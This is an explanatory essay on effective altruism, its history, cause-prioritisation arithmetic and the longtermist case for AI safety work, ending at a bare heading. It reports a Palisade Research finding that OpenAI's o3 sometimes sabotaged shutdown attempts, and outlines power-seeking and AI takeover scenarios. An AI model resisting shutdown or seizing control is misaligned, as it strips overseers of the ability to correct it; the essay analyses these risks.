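# Effective altruism and the reasons for working on AI safety

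## Effective altruism, AI safety and how they came together

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good and acting on them, and the movement of people who do this. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, through technical research or policy. Effective altruists built and funded a good part of the early field of AI safety, and outsiders often think the two are the same thing.

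Two people can do the same AI safety research for different reasons. In a hypothetical example, two colleagues study how to tell whether an AI system that behaves well in testing will keep behaving well afterwards, and they read the same papers and run the same experiments. One was a junior doctor who compared the good she could do in several careers, multiplying what was at stake in each by the chance that her work would help, and changed field because of the result. The other came across the problem as a doctoral student in mathematics and has been absorbed by it ever since, without ever making such a calculation.

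### The terms

*Effective Altruism* (MacAskill and Pummer, 2020) cites an estimate by GiveWell, which evaluates charities, that handing out bednets prevents one death from malaria for about $3,500. The US government typically values a life at around $9.5 million, some 2,700 times as much. Effective altruists look for other ways to do good this cheaply, and they are open in principle to any cause, whether malaria, factory farming or AI.

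Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. For example, a chatbot trained to earn high ratings from its users may learn to flatter them. An alignment researcher looks for a way to train it to answer honestly.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. A war that killed everyone or a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify. A plague that killed one person in ten would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

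Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a research programme costs a million dollars and has one chance in a thousand of preventing a disaster that would kill ten million people. Otherwise it achieves nothing. Its expected value is 0.001 × 10,000,000, or 10,000 lives. Spending the same million on bednets would save about 286 lives, going by GiveWell's figure for the cost of saving a life, and with far less doubt. The former doctor went into AI research because of a comparison like this. The programme's figures are invented, and much of the argument about AI safety is about where real ones could come from.

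Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, counting everyone who will ever live. On this view, a world of ten billion people with a welfare of 6 each is better than a world of five billion with 10 each, because 60 billion is more than 50 billion. Total utilitarianism fits well with longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet.

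An effective altruist need not accept any form of utilitarianism, including total utilitarianism. EA is a project that a person can take up for part of her life or leave to others, while utilitarianism is a theory of right and wrong, on which an act is right only if no available alternative would produce more well-being. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, and Pummer call it a "category mistake" to equate the two. MacAskill (2019) writes in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that EA sets no level of sacrifice, whereas a utilitarian must give up her own interests whenever others would gain more. He also reports a strong norm in the community against letting the end justify the means. An effective altruist also doesn't have to think that the good is a sum. She can give extra weight to the worst off, or care about equality for its own sake, and still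 want to know which charity helps most. The definition does require her, as a working assumption, to count everyone's well-being equally, which excludes charity that puts compatriots first.

MacAskill describes the definition as a piece of engineering, and he drew the line there so that people with many different moral views could accept it. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 people in the community, 52.8 per cent leaned towards utilitarianism and 3.9 per cent towards deontology, the family of theories that puts duties and rights before results. The percentages are rough, because respondents chose whether to take part and MacAskill met one who had misunderstood what "utilitarianism" meant. Critics who say that EA is utilitarian are wrong about what it commits people to, although about half of its members do seem to lean that way.

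AI safety requires EA even less. A bank that wants its AI agent to stop paying fraudsters has a reason to want safety work, and so does a parent who wants her children to live to old age. Neither has to decide whether AI matters more than malaria or have a view about people who do not exist yet. The history also supports this, since the first organisation to work on alignment began several years before the EA movement.

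### Separate beginnings

EA's moral starting point dates from November 1971, when the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote an essay about nine million refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, who were short of food and shelter. Giving What We Can, in *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, credits the essay with inspiring the modern effective giving movement. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) starts by assuming that it is bad when people suffer or die because they have no food, shelter or medical care. Singer adds the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, a person who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with the child's death.

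Most readers agree about the pond. Singer then points out that the principle takes no account of distance, so a stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim as a neighbour's child, as long as help can reach them both. It also takes no account of how many other people could help; nobody would excuse the passer-by because others were standing around the pond doing nothing. Singer concludes that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that it is wrong to buy new clothes to look well-dressed when the money could have kept another person from starving. He also offers a weaker principle, which requires us to act only when we need sacrifice nothing morally significant. He thinks even this version would transform life in rich countries.

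The essay is mostly about whether to give, while EA grew out of the question of what to give to. According to an October 2026 AFP report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, and in 2009 MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Ord's research found that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who does not compare them could easily lose 99 per cent of the good she might have done. The name "effective altruism" came later, when Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, needed an umbrella organisation. On 3 December 2011, seventeen people voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism.

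Singer argued that people ought to give, but EA's leaders later came to treat giving as optional. In a 2015 survey, 80 per cent of them did not want the definition of EA to include any duty to sacrifice, and MacAskill recalls that Giving What We Can won more pledges when it described giving as an opportunity rather than an obligation. In the 2017 survey of members, however, 56.5 per cent saw EA more as a duty and 37.7 per cent more as an opportunity.

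Concern about AI has different origins. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky had realised by 2003 that such a system might not share human values, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. Nobody called the problem "alignment" until more than a decade later. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. These posts led to LessWrong, the online forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to think more accurately by weighing evidence and probabilities.

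LessWrong also had a connection to Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) there in 2005, and a year later the institute helped to start Overcoming Bias, the group blog from which LessWrong grew. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute did little academic work on AI at first, although its members had worried about it for years. Its first large project was on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where AI was one of several topics and Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI grew too large and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller when it was published in 2014.

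The subject kept growing because of two claims that FHI researchers had worked out in papers. The first is that high intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour, since a very capable system could pursue almost any goal. The second is that dangerous behaviour would be common unless designers took care to prevent it, because many of the same things, such as gathering resources or avoiding being switched off, would be useful for quite different goals. A reader can accept both claims without being interested in EA, since neither is about charity or the sum of human welfare.

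The institute's accounts are further evidence that this work did not start as an EA programme. According to Sandberg's figures, 60 per cent of its money between 2005 and 2016 came from Oxford's Martin School, 20 per cent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors, some of whom may well have been effective altruists. But the large EA grants came only after *Superintelligence* had become well known.

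### The merger

Effective altruism and AI safety shared people before they shared money. Ord worked at FHI while he was building Giving What We Can, and FHI for a time shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to Sandberg, EA got the idea of existential risk and an interest in humanity's very long-run prospects from FHI, which in turn learned from EA to choose research topics by asking where its work would make a difference that nobody else's would. He was an insider for most of this history and warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased, but the movement of people between the two groups supports it.

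Funding followed in 2016 from Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It spends mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In May 2016, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority and that the organisation was placing a larger "bet" on it than on its other causes, though not necessarily a larger sum. He gave EA's usual reasons, which were that the problem was important, few people were working on it, and more work looked reasonably likely to help. On a general page about the cause, which has the same title, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that confident forecasts of the technology were "difficult or impossible".

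Karnofsky had not always thought this way. *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), published that September, describes how his opinion changed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit outside EA's charity-evaluating wing, had brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico in 2015. It helped to persuade him, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an article about Open Philanthropy's grant for a new research centre. The centre pursued the interests of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for a standard textbook on AI, who wanted to ensure that very capable machines would act in line with human values.

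By 2017 Open Philanthropy was spending $43 million a year on risks from advanced AI, 15 per cent of its total, compared with $118 million on global health and development. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Members' priorities were similar to Open Philanthropy's. In the 2017 survey, 41 per cent of respondents put extreme poverty first and 16 per cent put AI first. The Centre's definition of EA had support from people known for work on famine relief and from people who studied superintelligence. MacAskill's list of endorsers included Singer, Hassenfeld and Karnofsky, along with Ord of FHI and Nate Soares of MIRI.

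Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy, though the faculty may disagree.

The movement had already suffered a worse shock from one of its donors, Sam Bankman-Fried. He said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, a plan effective altruists call earning to give. He founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and in 2021 the FTX Foundation, which gave money to several EA organisations. The exchange went bankrupt in November 2022 and the foundation shut down. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

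EA lost a major funder within days, and many people will have first read about the movement in stories about the fraud. Its defenders could point out that MacAskill and Pummer had, two years earlier, limited the project to doing good "without violating constraints" such as those against lying and stealing, and that 80,000 Hours had admitted to promoting earning to give too heavily. That is a fair answer to the charge that EA approves of fraud, but a weaker one to the charge that people who talked so much about evidence had trusted the wrong man. The affair has no bearing on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

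The name remains contentious. The Standard's 2026 article opens with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, saying that he is not part of EA. It also notes that many in the Trump administration blame the movement for exaggerated fears about AI.

### Justification and motive

In his essay, Singer distinguishes between explaining a moral attitude and justifying it, a distinction that is useful well beyond famine. Most people do not feel they owe anything to starving strangers. The philosopher J. O. Urmson had suggested that this is because a society needs its members to refrain from killing and stealing if they are to live together, but can survive without their helping outsiders, so it enforces the prohibitions and leaves the help to individual generosity. Singer accepts that this may explain where people draw the line between duty and charity, but denies that it justifies drawing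 the line there.

Reasons for working on AI safety divide in the same way. A justification is a consideration that counts in favour of the work, regardless of who does it or how they feel about it. A motive is what brings a person to the work and keeps her there. The two can coincide, as they do for the former doctor, who is in the field because she believes her calculation is sound. If she had put the odds a thousand times too high, she would have lost that justification, even if she never found out and her motive stayed as strong as ever. The work might still be worth doing for another reason, such as protecting people who are alive now.

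Her colleague's case is the reverse. His curiosity explains why he is still working at nine in the evening, but it gives a donor little reason to fund him rather than a mathematician who is equally curious about knots. His work may still be as valuable as hers, for reasons he has never considered. He can also fit within EA, since MacAskill and Pummer say that even an effective altruist need not always be motivated by effective altruism. Even Yudkowsky started the first alignment institute because he wanted superhuman machines to arrive sooner.

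People who admire or dislike a movement can easily confuse its members' motives with evidence for their claims. One researcher may have taken a job in AI safety because her friends had or because the pay was good, and another may have given up medicine out of sincere concern for humanity, but their motives don't show whether the danger is real.

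## How effective altruists rank causes, and why AI scores high

Effective altruists compare whole problems much as the former doctor compared careers, and they call this cause prioritisation. They ask how big a problem is, how little attention it gets, and how much difference more work would make. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the movement, Karnofsky developed this framework around 2013 for the part of GiveWell that became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in late 2014.

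### Three ratios

The three factors are scale, tractability (80,000 Hours says "solvability") and neglectedness. In Cotton-Barratt's version each one is a ratio:

scale = good done / share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved / proportional increase in resources

neglectedness = proportional increase in resources / extra dollar

When we multiply the three, the share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in resources cancel out, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The formula works equally well for an extra worker.

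Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year and the world spends $10 million a year fighting it. Solving 1 per cent of the problem saves 1,000 lives. If doubling the budget would solve 5 per cent of the problem, a 1 per cent rise would solve about 0.05 per cent and save 50 lives. That rise costs $100,000, or $2,000 a life.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* recommends the three steps for work such as political advocacy and original research, where there are no good trial data. With such data, donors wouldn't need the steps because they could look up the cost of saving a life. Problems differ so much that the organisation scores them on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much, so it adds the scores for the three factors instead of multiplying them.

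How broadly a person defines a problem can change its ranking. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. Someone who wanted AI to rank first could compare a narrow part of it with other problems defined broadly.

### The probability of a catastrophe

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, its current profile of the problem, replaced a 2022 article in July 2025. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who co-wrote the new profile, explained when she introduced it that the older article's case was mostly theoretical.

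The profile's argument has five steps. Companies will probably build very capable AI systems that pursue long-term goals. Such systems may seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. They could take control from humanity permanently. People may build them without enough safeguards anyway, because they misjudge the danger or fear that a rival will get there first. Finally, few people are working on the problem, and more work would help.

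The first four steps determine how likely a catastrophe is, and therefore the scale of the problem. Some experiments support the second step. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down, even when instructed to allow them. 80,000 Hours calls such evidence suggestive and the incidents relatively minor. They show that the behaviour can occur, but not how likely it is to end in disaster.

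Effective altruists have relied on people's judgement to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at one in ten. Joe Carlsmith, whose report informed much of the 80,000 Hours profile, put the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5 per cent and later raised it to more than 10 per cent. In 2021 he asked a group of researchers to review his argument, and their estimates ranged from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent.

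Larger groups have given less extreme estimates. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent on average. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Another group of superforecasters, whom Carlsmith consulted in 2023, began with a median of 0.3 per cent for a catastrophe by 2070 and rose to 1 per cent after debating the question as a team.

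We can't average these numbers, because the questions differ. "Extremely bad" might include a disaster that falls short of extinction, which would not count in the tournament. Carlsmith asked only about power-seeking AI, which leaves out disasters that people cause by misusing AI. Building AI systems is also a different skill from forecasting their effects on the world, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer Grace's survey. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, which tells us less about how well they judge events decades away. Someone who considers all this could reasonably settle on 1 per cent or 10 per cent, and the scale of the problem would be ten times greater at 10 per cent.

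### Working it through

If the risk is the survey's 5 per cent and we count only the 8 billion people alive today, removing the whole risk would save 400 million lives in expectation, or 4 million for each percentage point of the problem solved. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts spending on AI alignment and control at about $1 billion a year, an upper estimate chosen to be cautious. Nobody has measured tractability, but if doubling this spending would solve 1 per cent of the problem, the extra billion would save 4 million lives in expectation. That is $250 per life, compared with about $3,500 for bednets.

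The answer changes a great deal with the two figures that are hardest to know. Here is the cost of saving one life under different assumptions:

| Risk of catastrophe | Doubling solves 1% of the problem | Doubling solves 0.1% | Doubling solves 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| 5% | $250 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| 0.38% | $3,300 | $33,000 | $330,000 |

If the risk is 5 per cent, AI work beats bednets as long as doubling spending would solve more than about 0.07 per cent of the problem. At the 0.38 per cent estimated by the tournament's superforecasters, it only just beats them, even in the table's most optimistic column. The calculations also favour AI by assuming that everyone alive today will still be alive when the catastrophe comes, and that one year of doubled spending is enough. If spending had to stay doubled for ten years, every figure in the table would be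 ten times higher.

80,000 Hours reaches a more confident conclusion, partly because it counts future generations when it assesses scale. It suggests that work on AI risk is "plausibly" a hundred times as valuable as work on the best global health programmes, which it rates as a hundred times as valuable as typical social work in the United States. But it warns against taking such scores at face value, and when its method makes one problem look 10,000 times as pressing as another, it does not believe the gap is that large. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems' scores differ by at least four points, which represents a factor of a hundred, and regards a difference of three points or fewer as a close call.

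Tractability is the weakest part of the case. In Grace's survey, most respondents said alignment was harder than other problems in AI, although 70 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. 80,000 Hours admits that progress is much harder to recognise in AI safety than in global health. According to its guide, some people, including Yudkowsky and Soares, think alignment is close to impossible with current methods and that the only answer is to stop building generally capable AI. Others, often employees of AI companies, expect to solve it as a normal part of developing their products.

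Extra alignment research looks like a poor investment if the problem is impossible, because the research will fail and the money should go to campaigns for a halt. It also looks like a poor investment if companies will solve the problem anyway, since it would add little. The case for funding it is strongest if the problem is hard but solvable, and most people in AI safety work on that assumption.

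### What happens as the field grows

AI safety is much less neglected than it used to be. Open Philanthropy's $43 million made it a major funder in 2017. The figure of $1 billion is 23 times that, although it covers the whole field rather than one donor. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A 2025 count by Stephen McAleese found about 1,100, roughly 600 of them in technical work. McAleese included only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and 80,000 Hours thinks the true number is now a few thousand.

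These estimates don't fit together well. A billion dollars among 1,100 people would be more than $900,000 each, so even allowing for the cost of computing, either the spending figure is too high or the headcount is too low. Both show rapid growth, though, and both are small compared with those for other causes. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs between 3,000 and 4,000 people.

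80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* explains why growth matters by comparing a problem to a fruit tree. The first people to arrive pick the fruit that is easiest to reach, and those who come later have to climb. The organisation thinks the returns are probably logarithmic, which means that each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. If R is the amount of resources and k is a constant, then

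share solved = k × ln R

and the share that one more dollar solves is k/R. When R rises tenfold, the value of one more dollar falls to a tenth of what it was. If a doubling always solves 1 per cent of the problem, that 1 per cent costs $100 million when the field spends $100 million a year, and $1 billion when it spends $1 billion. On 80,000 Hours' scale the field has lost two points.

If the comparison with 2017 were exact, an extra dollar today would do about 4 per cent as much good as it did then. The true fall is probably smaller. 80,000 Hours says that for a problem that needs a one-off solution, such as a malaria vaccine, what matters is the total ever spent on it. That total grows more slowly than the annual budget when the budget is rising fast. Tractability may also have risen, because researchers can now experiment on systems unlike any they had in 2017, and 80,000 Hours can point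 to many concrete projects that seem likely to help at least a little.

Some effective altruists think that neglectedness gets too much weight. *Against neglectedness* argues that the movement prizes it with "very little justification". If returns were constant, the number of people already working on a problem would make no difference until they had solved it. Returns can even increase while a field is tiny, since the tenth researcher can learn from nine colleagues. 80,000 Hours accepts that this can happen when fewer than about a hundred people are working on an issue. MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a measure of how existing work affects the value of additional work, so that the framework can handle all of these cases.

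Ranking causes is also difficult because people can work on a problem without meaning to. A company that wants its AI agent to follow instructions will pay engineers to make it do so, and some of what they learn may help with alignment. 80,000 Hours leaves this indirect effort out of its neglectedness score and instead lowers the tractability score, reasoning that others will already have tried many of the good ideas. This is sound in principle, but it makes the ranking depend even more on tractability, which nobody can measure.

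### From a ranking to a career

Even though AI scores high, whether a particular person should work on it depends on her counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if she takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. The former doctor lived in a rich country with plenty of doctors, so when she left medicine, most of her patients found another doctor. If an equally good researcher had been next in line for her new job, she would have added little there too. That was less likely in a field of 300 people than it would be in a field of several thousand.

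Personal fit can outweigh a large difference between causes. 80,000 Hours gives two points to someone who is a reasonable fit for a field and four to someone who could become a world leader in it, and the two extra points represent a factor of ten. On this scale, a brilliant campaigner for farm animals should switch to an adequate career in AI safety only if the AI problem is more than ten times as pressing. The mathematician would score well on fit, and 80,000 Hours might well have advised him to take his current job.

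Neel Nanda followed this kind of advice in choosing his career. As a mathematics undergraduate, he expected to go into finance or take a master's degree, and he was sceptical of longtermism. 80,000 Hours introduced him to AI safety researchers, and he decided that advanced AI was a danger to people alive today and that he could do something about it. In 2023 he joined Google DeepMind, where he leads an interpretability team, which studies how AI systems work on the inside.

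DeepMind is also one of the companies racing to build the technology that Nanda worries about, and people in AI safety have long disagreed about whether to work for such companies. Supporters say that safety techniques protect people only if developers use them, and that employees are best placed to make sure this happens. They also argue that if cautious people refuse these jobs, less cautious people will take them. Opponents reply that talented employees help a company move faster, which pushes its rivals to neglect safety, and that their presence makes the company look responsible. They add that employees may find the dangers harder to see once their salaries and friendships depend on the company.

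Replaceability weakens the arguments both for and against working at an AI company. If someone equally able would have taken the job, a new employee does little to speed up the race or to make the company safer. Her effect comes mostly from how she differs from the person she displaced. A job on a safety team is therefore easier to defend than one improving the company's products, if she is unusually skilled or unusually willing to object.

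Even then, the answer depends on whether a small gain in safety outweighs a small loss of time, and nobody can measure either. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* lists work at an AI company among the roles where a person could accidentally do a great deal of harm, and advises people in such roles to keep asking whether they are having a good effect. That advice is sensible, although following it means judging one's own employer.

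### The shift towards AI in 2025

In the document that contains this warning, 80,000 Hours also announced its 2025 decision to put its proactive effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn to do as wide a range of tasks as a person can. It thought that companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was limited time to influence the technology before laws and norms settled. It kept its older material online and continued to list other jobs, but it planned to do "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI.

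80,000 Hours said that its values had not changed and that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. It acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected as a result, which, under its own framework, makes an extra person working on them more valuable. It also said there was room for new organisations to advise on fields such as biosecurity and nuclear security. If progress in AI stalls, 80,000 Hours will have become less useful to people interested in other causes, for a smaller return than it hoped.

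The same logic applies within AI. 80,000 Hours now ranks three problems as almost equally pressing: loss of control over advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power in a few hands, and engineered pandemics. It estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, and that the number working directly on concentration of power is in the tens. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are otherwise equal, one more person does between ten and a hundred times as much good working on concentration of power as on alignment and control.

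Some fields are even more neglected, such as the moral status of digital minds and the governance of space. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, February 2026) compares AI to the plough and the steam engine, which changed how whole societies lived. A change of that size would raise many questions besides whether AI systems obey us. In October 2025, MacAskill had proposed that EA widen its work on the transition to advanced AI. Earlier that year, he and Fin Moorhouse had written about the "grand challenges" that very rapid progress might bring, and 80,000 Hours has since used the phrase in its guide.

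The framework can make such problems look more promising than they are. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to errors in back-of-the-envelope calculations, gives the example of allocating resources in space. The stakes may be whole galaxies and hardly anybody is working on the problem, so an extra worker seems very valuable. But if people can do useful work today on only a tiny part of the problem, doubling their number will not solve a fixed share of the whole. An accurate calculation would count only that part, so its estimate of the scale would be much smaller.

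Other causes are still worth working on if timelines are short, even for an effective altruist who accepts the case for AI. 80,000 Hours calls AGI by 2030 plausible but "far from guaranteed", and a plan that makes sense only if AGI arrives by then is a poor one if it doesn't. A bednet can save a child this year, whatever happens in 2030. Short timelines weaken the case for projects that take decades to produce results more than for faster ones, and 80,000 Hours suggests that people in any cause consider aiming for earlier results. It still recommends work on factory farming, global health and climate change, and it does not think that everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

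## The longtermist argument and its arithmetic

80,000 Hours places work on AI risk so far ahead of global health partly because it counts future generations. The argument for counting them has three premises: future people matter as much as people alive today, there may be vast numbers of them, and we can affect whether they live and how well. Someone who accepts all three has reason to judge a charity or a career mainly by its effects on people who will not be born for centuries.

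The first premise is the easiest to accept. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, ask the reader to choose between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from it a hundred years from now. It seems clear that we should save the two. Anyone who disagrees must discount suffering simply because it happens later, and even a small discount compounds. At 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 as much as a life today. If the population stays the same size, the whole future then counts for no more than about a hundred years would without discounting.

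*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), the main statement of the argument, assumes a discount rate of zero. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument. They report that nearly all moral philosophers agree with a rate of zero. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists by Drupp and colleagues, 38 per cent agreed.

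### Astronomical numbers

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at about 10¹³ (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived for a century, or about three billion seconds, every second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. If the people were computer simulations that used the full power of each star, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

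Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, although his argument may seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. A delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. If the resources would last a billion years, raising the chance of using them by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years, which is 1 per cent of that time. A total utilitarian should therefore wait fifty years if doing so would make a dangerous technology one percentage point safer. According to the EA Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, people now usually use the phrase to mean the loss of the future altogether, rather than the loss from reaching it late.

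*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on space travel. It uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people see it the other way round. With today's population, the second war would kill only about 80 million more people than the first, but it would also end a human history that could otherwise continue for another billion years.

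Bostrom put a number on that history. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years, at a hundred years each, makes 10¹⁶ lives. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸

and a cut in existential risk that small is worth 100 million lives, or a hundred times the value of saving a million people. The multiplication is correct, though it assumes that humanity would otherwise last the full billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad, who disputes this assumption among others, argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* that such estimates exaggerate the value of reducing risk.

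Bostrom's calculation also leaves out the cost of reducing risk. It estimates the value of a small reduction, but a donor needs to know whether her money can achieve one.

### Persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. They define the far future as everything more than a hundred years from now. They compare other spending with bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives in the near future. Strong longtermism holds only if $100 spent on something else does many times more good than this after the first hundred years.

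The obvious objection is that our influence fades over time. Repainting a school makes its pupils' days a little more pleasant, but the school may not exist in two hundred years. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis. They agree that it is true of some decisions but think it is false of others, because the world has persistent states, which are conditions that tend to last an extremely long time once the world enters them.

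Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that the wind is blowing around a putting green. The ball keeps moving on the grass, but if it drops into a hole it stays there. Most gusts make no difference after a few seconds, but one that decides which hole the ball falls into makes a difference for as long as the ball lies there. Similarly, an action can have lasting effects if the world may soon settle into one of two persistent states, one much better than the other, and the action changes the odds.

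Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve a second time. Survival is also persistent, but less so, because humanity could survive this century and still die out in the next.

An AI takeover could also last a long time. In Greaves and MacAskill's scenario, a system as capable as a person designs better versions of itself until it is far more capable than any human. It then gathers resources and removes threats to its survival. Once in control, it could watch everything people did and copy itself indefinitely, and it would not age.

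The same technology could make a dictatorship permanent, even if the AI did exactly what its owner wanted. An authoritarian country that built superintelligent AI well before its rivals could use it to dominate the world. An AI police force could stop rebellions before they began, and an army of machines would not stage a coup. Many dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, but this dictator could hand power to an AI that shared his goals, or perhaps to a digital copy of his brain.

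The AI scenarios also make the argument acceptable to more people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so extinction does not wrong the people who never exist. But after a takeover there may still be an enormous population of subjugated humans or conscious machines, whose lives could go well or badly. Greaves and MacAskill say that this difference matters on most plausible moral theories. The exceptions are views on which we cannot compare two futures if they contain different people, and they reject these views for that reason. Even a pessimist who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness has reason to make it less miserable.

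The idea answers the washing-out objection best in the case of extinction, because we know that extinct species stay extinct. The claim that a machine or a dictator could hold power for millions of years is a prediction about technology that nobody has built. A ruler who had rivals or unreliable machines might last no longer than earlier empires did.

### Counting the future

To get from persistent states to a number, Greaves and MacAskill need to know how many people the future holds. They take six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry:

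| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

These are the totals if each scenario comes true. When we weight them by their probabilities, the largest scenarios dominate the expected number of lives. If humanity will either end tomorrow or spread across the Milky Way, and the chance that it spreads is one in ten thousand, the expected number of future lives is still 10³². A 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number.

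Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and call it a minimum. Because they don't want the argument to depend entirely on small chances of settling the galaxy, they also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴. The low estimate corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of the Solar System scenario without digital minds, and no chance of anything larger. The restricted estimate includes only ten billion people a century on Earth for a million years. Greaves and colleagues also reach 10¹⁴, from a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years at the same population.

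Some evidence supports the durations, such as the fossil record of other mammals and what astronomers know about the Sun, but the probabilities are judgements. According to the critical essay *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, an earlier draft of the paper assumed "at least" 10¹⁵ future people. The main estimate in the 2021 version is a billion times larger. The two estimates are compatible because both are minimums, but no discovery about the universe explains the difference.

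### The estimate for AI

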